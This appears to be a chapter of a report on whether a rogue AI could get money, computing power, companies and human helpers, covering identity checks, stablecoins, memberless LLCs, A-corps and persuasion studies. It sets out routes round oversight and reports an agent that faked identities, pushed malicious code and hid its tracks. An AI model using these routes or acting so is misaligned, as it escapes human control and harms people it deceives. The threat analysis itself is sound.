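Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for uses beyond shopping. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues suggested extending existing website login standards so that an agent would carry a credential identifying its user and what that user had delegated to it. The A-corp register proposed in *How to Count AIs* would serve a similar purpose for an agent with its own registered company. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they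 are. Each issuer would give a person only one, so an AI would have trouble gathering many, but people could still lend theirs to an AI.

A rogue AI would have little reason to enrol in these schemes. As long as shops accept ordinary card payments from customers without an agent credential, it could pay as if it were human. The schemes would constrain it only if most legitimate agents carried credentials and sellers became wary of automated customers without them. For now, the schemes mainly help honest agents avoid being mistaken for bots.

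### How strict other suppliers are

Banks have the strictest checks of any supplier a threat actor might need. Other suppliers check different things for different reasons, and some barely check at all.

| Supplier | What it checks | Rules and their status |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Name, date of birth, address and number, plus the owners of companies | US federal rules in force; FinCEN narrowed the ownership check in February 2026 |
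| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Much the same as banks, where governments apply FATF's standards | By 2026, 95 of 130 jurisdictions in a FATF survey required a licence or registration |
| Stablecoin issuers | The customers who deal with them directly, but not everyone who later holds the coin | A US law of July 2025 places issuers under bank-style rules, with effect by January 2027 at the latest |
| Cloud computing | Often an email address, a phone number and a payment card | The US Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalised them by the end of 2025 |
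| Advanced chips | The destination and the buyer, for exports | US export licences apply; the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would drop a broader worldwide framework |
| SIM cards | An identity document in most countries | National rules differ; the US and UK have had no general requirement for prepaid cards |
| DNA synthesis | The customer, often their institution, and the sequence ordered | A 2024 US framework covers federally funded buyers; a May 2025 order told officials to revise or replace it |

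The US cloud proposal would have required providers of rented computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to learn enough about every customer to tell who was foreign. The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 but had not published a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The revocation left in place the January 2021 order that had called for the identity checks. Without a binding rule, providers mostly rely on the customer's bank to check identity, since anyone who pays by card has passed a check somewhere. Providers that accept cryptocurrency may not have even that assurance.

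US officials want to keep advanced chips away from particular countries and military users, so chip exporters look at where a shipment is going and who will use it. Someone who buys a gaming graphics card in a shop in their own country usually shows no identification. The largest buyers order tens of thousands of data-centre chips at a time, and their suppliers know them well for commercial reasons.

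Banks and websites often use a phone number to confirm a customer's identity. By 2021, more than 150 governments required buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In countries without such a rule, a phone number is weak evidence of anything except that the customer has a phone.

Firms that make DNA to order care most about what the customer wants and whether she plausibly should have it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen both the sequence and the customer. For a sensitive order, a genuine passport may not be enough, because the firm may want evidence of a laboratory and a legitimate project. A person who lends her name to an AI agent so it can get a bank account might therefore be of little use to it in ordering DNA, unless she also has a suitable job. But in the US,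 the 2024 framework applies to firms only through buyers who receive federal research money, so firms largely decide for themselves how strictly to treat everyone else.

### Cryptocurrency without an account

Cryptocurrency lets an AI agent hold money without a legal identity. A wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, one that works like an address for receiving funds and a private one that authorises spending them. Free software can generate the keys in a moment. If the owner keeps the private key instead of leaving it with an exchange, the wallet is "unhosted", and no company has to approve the owner or know their name.

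Bitcoin's price swings make it awkward for paying bills. Stablecoins solve this because their issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. By mid-2025 there were more than 250 stablecoins, worth over $300 billion in total, according to FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). People can bypass regulated companies by sending stablecoins between unhosted wallets, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Highlights Illicit Finance Risks in Stablecoins and Wallets* (2026). Few governments have written rules specifically for stablecoins, and FATF does not require any beyond those that already cover cryptocurrency businesses, according to CMS's *FATF* (2026). But some issuers can freeze coins in a particular wallet, and FATF wants issuers to have this ability.

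The transfers are public on most networks, so anyone can follow coins from wallet to wallet. Invezz's *FATF targets stablecoin wallets* (2026) explains that this doesn't reveal the owner, because the addresses are pseudonymous. The same is true when the owner is an AI.

Identity checks apply again when the owner converts the coins to ordinary money through a licensed exchange. An exchange that follows FATF's standards identifies its customers much as a bank does. It must also follow the Travel Rule, which requires it to obtain and keep information about the sender and recipient of a transfer and pass it on with the payment. An AI agent that had received coins in an unhosted wallet would therefore need a customer of the exchange to convert them to dollars.

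How reliably this happens varies by country. FATF (2026) surveyed governments for its seventh update on cryptocurrency rules and found that 91 of 109 had passed Travel Rule legislation, up from 85 of 117 the year before. But 55 of those 91, or 60 per cent, had taken no supervisory or enforcement action on it. (The update's summary gives the share as "almost half".) FATF's network has 205 jurisdictions, and governments reported their own progress without independent verification. FATF and its regional partners had assessed 149 jurisdictions by April 2026 and found only one fully compliant with the cryptocurrency standard and 51 largely compliant.

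Some services exchange cryptocurrency without a conventional company in the middle. FATF's standards don't cover truly decentralised arrangements, which run as software that nobody controls, because there is nobody to whom the standards could readily apply. They do cover arrangements that somebody controls, even if the authorities can't identify that person, but only four jurisdictions had imposed licensing or registration requirements on these, and two had licensed or registered one. Both kinds of service mostly exchange one cryptocurrency for another, though, so someone who needs dollars in a bank account still has to find a buyer.

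Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, 84 per cent of it in stablecoins. This was under 1 per cent of all cryptocurrency transaction volume, which suggests that cryptocurrency is not mainly a criminal tool. The $154 billion is more relevant to whether a rogue AI could receive and move money this way, because it is far more than most scenarios would require.

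### Whether checks would stop a rogue AI

Identity checks may not be enough to make rogue AI harmless. The argument that they are enough rests on three claims: serious harm takes money or computing power at scale, both pass through accounts whose holders have to identify themselves, and an AI can't pass an identity check.

Scale is the weakest part of this argument. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would need enormous data centres, but stealing one company's secrets might take only one capable agent and a few servers. Suppose a leading model's stored parameters take up 5 terabytes. Running it would require at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or eight servers of eight chips. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, those servers would cost about $1.4 million a year and could run many copies of the model at once. That is comparable to the RAND report's $1 million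 budget for a crime syndicate, and a smaller model would cost less.

Most ordinary money passes through identity-checked accounts, but cryptocurrency can change hands many times before it reaches one. Buyers of computing power often face only the indirect check that comes with a payment card. Some providers have rented out servers with eight high-end AI chips without asking for any identification. An AI agent still running inside a company may not need to buy computing power if it can misuse what the company has given it.

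An AI can't become a bank's customer in its own name, but it could still use an account. A person can pass the identity check herself and then authorize an agent to use her account, or secretly lend it her name. A false identity might also get through. In each case, the AI's access depends on things it doesn't control. The person might change her mind, talk to the police or notice odd payments, and the bank might discover the fraud. Checks therefore slow a rogue AI down, raise its costs and make it easier to catch, and these effects grow with the amount of money it tries to move.

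Researchers disagree about how much the lack of a legal identity would limit a rogue AI's access to computing power. Some think a rogue AI could probably make money from online crime but would have trouble turning it into hardware. Law enforcement has long struggled with online crime, but governments can regulate the suppliers of computing power. A larger operation is also easier to find and shut down.

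Others answer that small purchases would be very hard to block. Powerful chips are already scattered around the world, many of them untracked, and some countries would keep loose rules even if the US and its allies tightened theirs. An AI that split its operation into many small, separate parts might survive losing several of them. People who hold this view still expect governments to shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and they don't claim that rogue AIs could compete with large companies for chips. They expect the restrictions to become more effective as new chips replace the untracked ones.

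The two sides are partly talking about different amounts of hardware. The evidence favours the pessimists for a few servers, because the cloud proposal did not become binding in the two years after it appeared, and thieves and fraudsters already move billions in cryptocurrency. But the optimists have the better case for the amount AIs would need to rival a major developer, even without a law aimed at AI. Tens of thousands of chips need a building, a large electricity supply and a manufacturer willing to ship in bulk, and all of those suppliers would want to know who was paying.

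## Contracts, property and companies

Suppliers who check who is paying usually also want to be able to sue a customer who doesn't pay. Knowing a customer's identity doesn't guarantee that the customer can be sued. A British dairy cow, for example, has a numbered ear tag and a cattle passport, and officials can trace it from farm to farm, but it can't own property or make binding promises because it lacks legal personality.

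Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that natural persons have legal personality simply because they are human, while juridical persons, such as companies, have it because the law grants it to them. Most juridical persons are groups of people, but they also include temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so Chesterman sees little doubt that a state could grant AI systems some kind of personality too. He thinks states are not obliged to do so and, for now, should not.

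A payment company can register an AI agent and give it a credential, but Michalski (2018) points out in *How to Sue a Robot* that robots are legally property and can neither sue nor be sued.

### Contracts that software makes

A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce. Each party must be able to sue and be sued over those promises. An AI agent can do neither, so it can't be a party. It also can't be an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who makes contracts on another's behalf, because agency law requires both the agent and the person it acts for to be legal persons, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*.

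Businesses nevertheless routinely let software make deals, and the law holds them to the results. Suppose the AI agent at Amina's bakery orders flour from a mill, and the mill's software accepts the order. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The contract is between Amina and the mill. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, whose slips bind the writer.

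Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

Holding people to whatever their software does can be harsh when the software does something bizarre. If Amina's agent ordered forty tonnes of flour, a mill that knew how small her bakery was would probably realise that something had gone wrong. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such cases in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if they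 knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

These rules assume that somebody is using the software, and a rogue AI has no such user. If a mill sent a rogue AI goods on credit, the mill might have nobody to bill. If the AI paid and the mill sent nothing, the AI couldn't sue. Neither problem arises when the customer pays in advance and the goods arrive, which is how most small online purchases work. But both matter in a lease, a loan or a five-year electricity contract, where each side needs to be able to enforce the other's promises. That is one reason Andon Market needed a company on its lease.

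### Companies with no members

A company can sign a lease, so an AI agent that controlled a company would have much of what it otherwise lacks. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to create a company with no humans in it. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract called the operating agreement.

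Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. She transfers to the company the equipment that the software runs on, along with any intellectual property rights in it.
4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

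The software still has no legal personality, but the company does, and its operating agreement makes the software's decisions the company's. The company could buy a house, hire a lawyer or sue a supplier. The authorities could regulate, sue or dissolve the company, as they could any other LLC.

The main dispute is over the last step, whether an LLC can survive the departure of its only member. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change or remove. He points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that New York's statute gives a memberless company 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. He needs the courts of only one state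 to agree, because US states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki expects companies run by software to do best in crime, where their advantage over human-run companies is greatest. They would be hard to catch and impossible to punish because they have no bodies, and the company's name would conceal that no human was in charge. US states mostly don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can quickly move to another. States also compete for registrations, which discourages them from being strict. A company run by software could also form others because, in Bayern's words, which LoPucki quotes, legal personhood "can be granted by anyone who already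 has it".

A judge can't jail software but can seize a company's house and bank balance, so "impossible to punish" goes too far. A registered company is easier to find than an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet. LoPucki also assumed that software could run a profitable business, which was doubtful in 2018. Luna has since run a shop, though at a loss.

Matthew Scherer doubts that Bayern's method works at all. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies mainly on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He argues that members or managers are meant to run a company under the uniform act, and that New York's use of "him or her" for managers indicates that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control. He also expects judges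 to reject Bayern's reading as absurd.

Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute allows an LLC to continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC that has no members yet, with no default time limit. Companies have also managed other companies for decades, so "him or her" can't mean that every manager is human.

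On absurdity, he asks who would bring the case and what the court could do for them. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. If a judge dissolved the company, somebody would have to decide who gets the house, even though the seller was paid in full and the neighbours have lost nothing.

Bayern has the better argument about the statutes' wording. But the statutes seem to allow memberless companies mainly to cover temporary gaps, such as when a lawyer registers a company before its owners have joined. A judge could accept those gaps and still refuse to recognise a company designed never to have members again. A refusal seems more likely if the first case to reach court is about fraud rather than a house.

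Bayern also proposes alternatives that don't depend on the disputed step. Two LLCs could be each other's only member, or a few people who support the project could remain as members under an agreement that lets them interfere with the software only if they all consent. One cooperative member might be enough, though Bayern concedes that this version is fragile because she could rewrite the agreement and keep the money. In every version, a rogue AI needs a person to form the first company. If the courts reject the versions without human members, it also needs people to remain as members and not interfere.

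No well-documented example of a memberless company run by software has appeared, and no court seems to have ruled on one. Operating agreements are private, so such a company could exist without outsiders knowing. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have changed their business laws to accommodate companies run entirely through computer code. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that explored, as a matter of legal theory, whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming LLC set up for a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that coordinates online using blockchain software.

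Courts have come close to the question twice. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled against Ooki DAO, which ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, after nobody appeared to defend it, and imposed a penalty of more than $640,000. The case illustrated Bayern's warning that software in charge of a company would need to know when to hire a lawyer, but it didn't test his theory, because Ooki DAO had human participants. In 2025 a federal appeals court denied copyright in a picture because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had named his AI system as its author. The court reasoned in part that authors must be able to own property, which machines can't.

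### Laws that narrow the path

Bayern's method depends on the LLC because corporations, the form most large US businesses take, must have human directors. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, other firms can have any legal person as a manager, including another company. The article proposes keeping this distinction and allowing AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations.

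The UK requires every company to have at least one human director. Until recently, Companies House, which keeps the UK register, did little to check that the people named on it were real. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, usually by matching their face to a photo document. Existing directors must do so when their company files its next annual statement, so the last of them should finish around November 2026. Anyone who acts as a director without verification commits an offence. An AI agent that wanted a UK company would need a real person on the register, although that person could still follow the agent's instructions.

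The US has moved in the other direction. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their ownership to FinCEN, which would have gone some way towards closing the gap LoPucki described. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the US must now report. A memberless LLC formed in the US could therefore exist without telling the federal government that it has no members, though it would probably still have trouble with a bank's ownership check.

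Some US states have gone further and passed laws against legal personality for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws enacted in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and at the end of June bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Tennessee's status is unclear, because AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that both chambers had already approved a bill excluding AI from the legal definition of a natural person, and that it was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April.

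Supporters of these laws mostly want to stop companies from dodging blame. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes Cody Maynard, who proposed the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worries that a company whose self-driving car crashed might blame the car. Chesterman similarly argues that if the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing. The Regulatory Review article objects that the laws are premature and too categorical while the evidence on AI cognition is still coming in, but this has little bearing on companies.

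The laws already in force may not close Bayern's route. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that the Idaho and Utah measures stop government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. An official who registers an LLC recognises the company, and the terms of its operating agreement about software are a private matter. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*. Read literally, the bill might also outlaw a shop like Andon Market, where an AI pays the suppliers with the owners' permission.

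### Registered companies for AIs

LoPucki wanted to keep algorithms from running companies. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib instead argue that the law should require important AI agents to act through registered companies, which they call A-corps, so that courts have something to confiscate. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it and AIs would run it. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to buy supplies but not to borrow.

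A-corps are meant to let the law penalize an AI itself, as well as trace its actions to a human owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be strange for the law to be able to punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could most easily have dropped it. They think an AI agent will often be in the employee's position. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid fines even if it doesn't care about the law. A-corps that let unreliable AIs spend their money would tend to go bankrupt, leaving those whose AIs work towards consistent goals.

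However, an AI with bad goals could spend the same money on causing harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that AI systems often develop bad goals, and that a misaligned manager (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could seize an A-corp's assets for its own projects. Competition between A-corps might weed out badly run ones, but a company whose managers all share the same bad goal could be well run. Fines deter only those who expect to remain within a court's reach. An AI that planned to escape human control could obey every law for years while its company bought computers, and nothing in the company register would look wrong.

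The risk an A-corp adds depends on what the AI could do without one. A rogue AI can already hold cryptocurrency that no register lists, and it would have little reason to move that money somewhere a court could take it. Registration looks useful for an agent that already works openly for a human owner and has slightly wrong goals, because a fine could change what it does. The danger comes from an AI that is both hostile and patient, since an A-corp would let it buy land, borrow and sue without going through people.

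A-corps are still only a proposal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, so they propose legal mandates. Companies could flee to lenient places, as LoPucki worries, so their plan would impose the mandates at points an AI business can't easily avoid, such as access to US markets and computing power.

### Control without ownership

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey built, shows how controlling money differs from owning it. It began posting on X in 2024, and that July the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support it. In October it started promoting Goatseus Maximus, a joke cryptocurrency that somebody else had launched, whose market value briefly passed $1 billion. Fans sent coins to a wallet linked to the bot, and journalists called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

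Truth Terminal's posts helped drive the price, but Ayrey controlled the wallet. He was the one who could sell the coins, owe tax on them or report a theft. He has planned a non-profit organisation to look after the bot's assets until the law allows an AI to own itself. For now, the "AI millionaire's" money legally belongs to a person or an organisation.

If the software alone had instead held the wallet's private key, it could have spent the coins without asking anyone. But if a thief had copied the key and emptied the wallet, the software couldn't have sued to get the coins back, whereas Ayrey could have asked a court to freeze them when they reached an exchange. The software couldn't have insured the coins either, because an insurance policy is a contract and needs a policyholder. Proving title, meaning legal ownership, would have been just as hard, because a private key shows only control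 of a wallet, and a thief with a copy has the same proof. Buying a house would have required an owner's name for the land records.

Other people might be able to claim what such an agent holds. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains that property law relies on tracing things to an owner, and can reassign abandoned property when the original owner can't be traced. Fagan argues that AI systems that copy themselves and earn their own money complicate these rules. A court might award an escaped agent's earnings to the company that built it, or treat them as abandoned. If the agent stole the money, the victims would have the better claim.

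An agent in this position can adapt by paying in advance, dealing in small amounts and accepting that some suppliers will cheat it. This approach is tolerable if the agent only needs to rent a few servers for a month. It would seriously handicap an AI trying to acquire the kind of secure headquarters Karnofsky describes, because land and buildings need an owner who can defend the title.

Human criminals have part of this problem too. A drug dealer can't sue a customer who doesn't pay, though he can usually own a house in his own name until the police seize it. Because dealers can't use the courts, they rely on threats, family ties and a reputation for paying their debts.

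## Trust, reputation and office

A drug dealer's customers have heard that he pays his debts, his cousins keep quiet for him, and the people who work for him do as he says. These are three parts of social standing. Reputation is a record of past behaviour that other people can check or hear about. Relationships are ties to particular people who will take risks for someone, such as a friend who lends money without a contract. Office is a position whose orders people obey whoever holds it. A footballer who gets a red card leaves the pitch even if he doesn't respect the referee.

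An AI agent might not need trust, reputation or office if it could talk strangers into helping. Researchers have measured how often strangers agree to requests in person and remotely, and how well AI systems persuade people compared with human experts.

### Asking in person

The most quoted figure on this subject is that asking in person is 34 times as effective as asking by email. It comes from the first of two experiments in *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), in which 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire without pay. The students were randomly assigned to ask face to face on campus or by email from their own university accounts, using scripts that were as alike as possible. Those who asked in person got an average of 7.15 yeses out of ten, while those who sent emails got 0.21.

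The email group had only 19 students, so an average of 0.21 means four yeses from 190 emails. If four more people had agreed, the ratio would have been 17 instead of 34. The gap is far too big to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

The gap was much smaller in the second experiment. Sixty students asked people who had already agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for $1 whether they would also proofread a document for free. On average, 5.43 out of seven people agreed in person and 2.43 by email, a ratio of about 2.2. The email figure is rough because only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire, and Roghanizad and Bohns simulated a full sample by drawing repeatedly from those 44.

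People trusted the students more when they met them, and the students did not expect this. In the first experiment, students who asked in person and students who asked by email both expected about five in ten people to agree. Roghanizad and Bohns think that someone sending an email knows her intentions are good and forgets that the recipient sees only a suspicious message from a stranger.

The two researchers later compared more ways of asking, in a study where 490 people asked 1,490 others for help with proofreading (Carrier Management, 2021). Asking in person worked best, followed by video or phone, then email and text messages. According to the National Association of Realtors, a US trade body for estate agents, video and audio requests were 86 per cent more effective than email, and requests in person were 67 per cent more effective than video and audio. Together these figures make asking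 in person about three times as effective as email (1.86 × 1.67 ≈ 3.1), close to the result of the earlier proofreading experiment. This later study is the closest to a replication, as no independent team appears to have repeated either study.

A factor of three matters little to an agent that can ask thousands of people. Even at the first experiment's rate of about 2 per cent, a thousand emails would find about twenty people willing to fill in a form. But it matters a lot if the agent needs a yes from one particular person, such as the caretaker who has the keys to a building, because he would probably call the police if the agent emailed him a thousand times.

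The experiments involved small, harmless favours, and the askers were all human. They don't show how many people would agree to something risky, either in person or by email.

### AI persuaders

Once a conversation has started, AI systems can be more persuasive than trained humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, then rated their agreement again.

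The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a control conversation on a nonpolitical topic did, but the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

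The last experiment involved real money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. That makes the AI more than three times as effective. (An earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times.)

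The £1 was a bonus participants had just received, so giving it away cost them little. The experiment also took place entirely in text, which suits a language model but prevents a human canvasser from using her face and voice. Both the model and the human persuaders also relied on the social standing of others. People had probably heard of Save the Children and had good reason to think that a university study would pass on their money. An AI agent writing to a stranger on its own behalf would have neither advantage.

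Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask anyone to do anything risky or illegal, so their results may not carry over to such requests. The AI asked for donations by explaining what the money would achieve. Accurate facts about a crime would mostly put people off, so an AI would probably do better to hide the purpose of its request. The experiments offer some evidence that this could work, because participants were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

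The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An accomplice who has to keep a secret for a year therefore needs a more lasting reason than a persuasive conversation.

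These results are consistent with the finding that asking in person works better, because the experiments measure different stages. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in their experiments on opinions, and they acknowledge that such a sustained exchange is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Roghanizad and Bohns measured whether strangers responded at all, and almost nobody who received an email did. Once people are listening, a face may add little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. So an AI agent probably has the most trouble at the start, when a human would mention a mutual friend or a job title.

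People might also stop listening when they learn they are talking to an AI, as some of Andon Market's job applicants nearly did. But in research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, messages were just as persuasive when labelled as AI-written.

### Reputation

Reputation is the easiest of the three parts of social standing to build remotely. A buyer on an online marketplace looks at a seller's ratings and usually never meets the seller. An AI agent could earn the same ratings by delivering good work for long enough, as long as the platform let it keep an account.

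People can also build a reputation in order to abuse it. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Anyone could read its code and propose changes, but, like much open-source software, it depended on a volunteer maintainer to decide which changes to accept. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. He did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that used the tool. An engineer named Andres Freund found it by chance after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Jia Tan had done more than two years of real work without showing a face, and nobody has publicly established who was using the name.

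An AI agent attempted a much quicker version in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to solve its challenge by putting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

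When people questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm from this or the agents' other unsanctioned actions, which all took place between 25 and 28 July.

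The fake identities were at most a few days old, so they had no record for the maintainer to check. A new account gains little from the praise of other new accounts. Jia Tan's accomplices, if they were separate people, also lacked a record, but Jia Tan had a long list of useful contributions. An AI agent that writes good code could contribute to dozens of projects at once, which would exhaust a human. The Mythos 5 agent was trying to finish a task and had no reason to spend two years on it.

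The case is weak evidence about what an agent would do elsewhere. AISI had made the conditions unusually permissive, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its instructions. AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. It credits human review and wariness of AI-generated code with stopping the worst outcomes, though narrowly in several cases. Maintainers may become more suspicious as they hear about such attempts, which would make it slower for all newcomers to earn a reputation.

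### Relationships

A good reputation persuades strangers to do ordinary business, but it would persuade few of them to risk prison. Criminals often work with relatives, old friends or people they met in prison, partly because each could get the others into trouble by talking. An AI agent has no relatives and can't go to prison, so an accomplice has little hold over it. The accomplice also can't easily tell whether they are dealing with an AI, a fraudster or an undercover police officer.

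People do become attached to AI systems, though. The clearest large-scale example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found unusually warm. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI responded to the protests by restoring the model for paying customers within days. In early 2026 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep it, but the company went ahead.

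The users defended GPT-4o, though no one has documented any plan or request from the model. An agent that deliberately cultivated its users might get more help from them. It could also maintain close relationships with far more people at once than any human ringleader could. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1 per cent is several hundred thousand people. If one in a thousand of those would take a serious risk for the model, it would have several hundred helpers.

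Nobody has measured that rate, and the campaign is a poor guide to it, because writing posts, signing petitions and cancelling subscriptions are legal and easy. The users were also powerless once OpenAI switched the model off in the app. A rogue copy running elsewhere would have to find them and convince them that it was the GPT-4o they knew, and fraudsters could make the same claim.

At least one man has taken an enormous risk with a chatbot's encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion he had created on the app Replika, and it had responded approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. His motive was revenge for a colonial massacre, so the chatbot seems to have strengthened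 a plan he already had. Persuading someone to adopt an AI's own plan would probably be harder, and a man in Chail's state of mind would be unreliable for a job that needed care.

### Office

Nobody can earn an office through good work alone, because someone with authority has to appoint them. The alternative is to impersonate someone who holds one, and fraudsters had done this by video before AI agents could do much.

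In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected a fraud. Then he joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom the fraudsters had faked with AI from existing recordings. He stopped doubting and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police put the loss at HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

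The employee had been right to distrust the message, but seeing familiar faces on the call changed his mind. An AI agent could now produce such a call itself, so it can sometimes gain the advantages of presence as well as the authority of an office. However, the impersonation fails once somebody phones the real officeholder, and many companies require a second employee to approve large payments. The fraudsters also needed five bank accounts to receive the money, so somebody's legal identity was involved.

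Albania has openly appointed an AI system, Diella, to government office. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot helping citizens use government services online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in government purchasing, where corruption is a long-standing problem. He promised that public tenders would become completely incorruptible. Its avatar, wearing traditional dress, addressed parliament in a recorded video.

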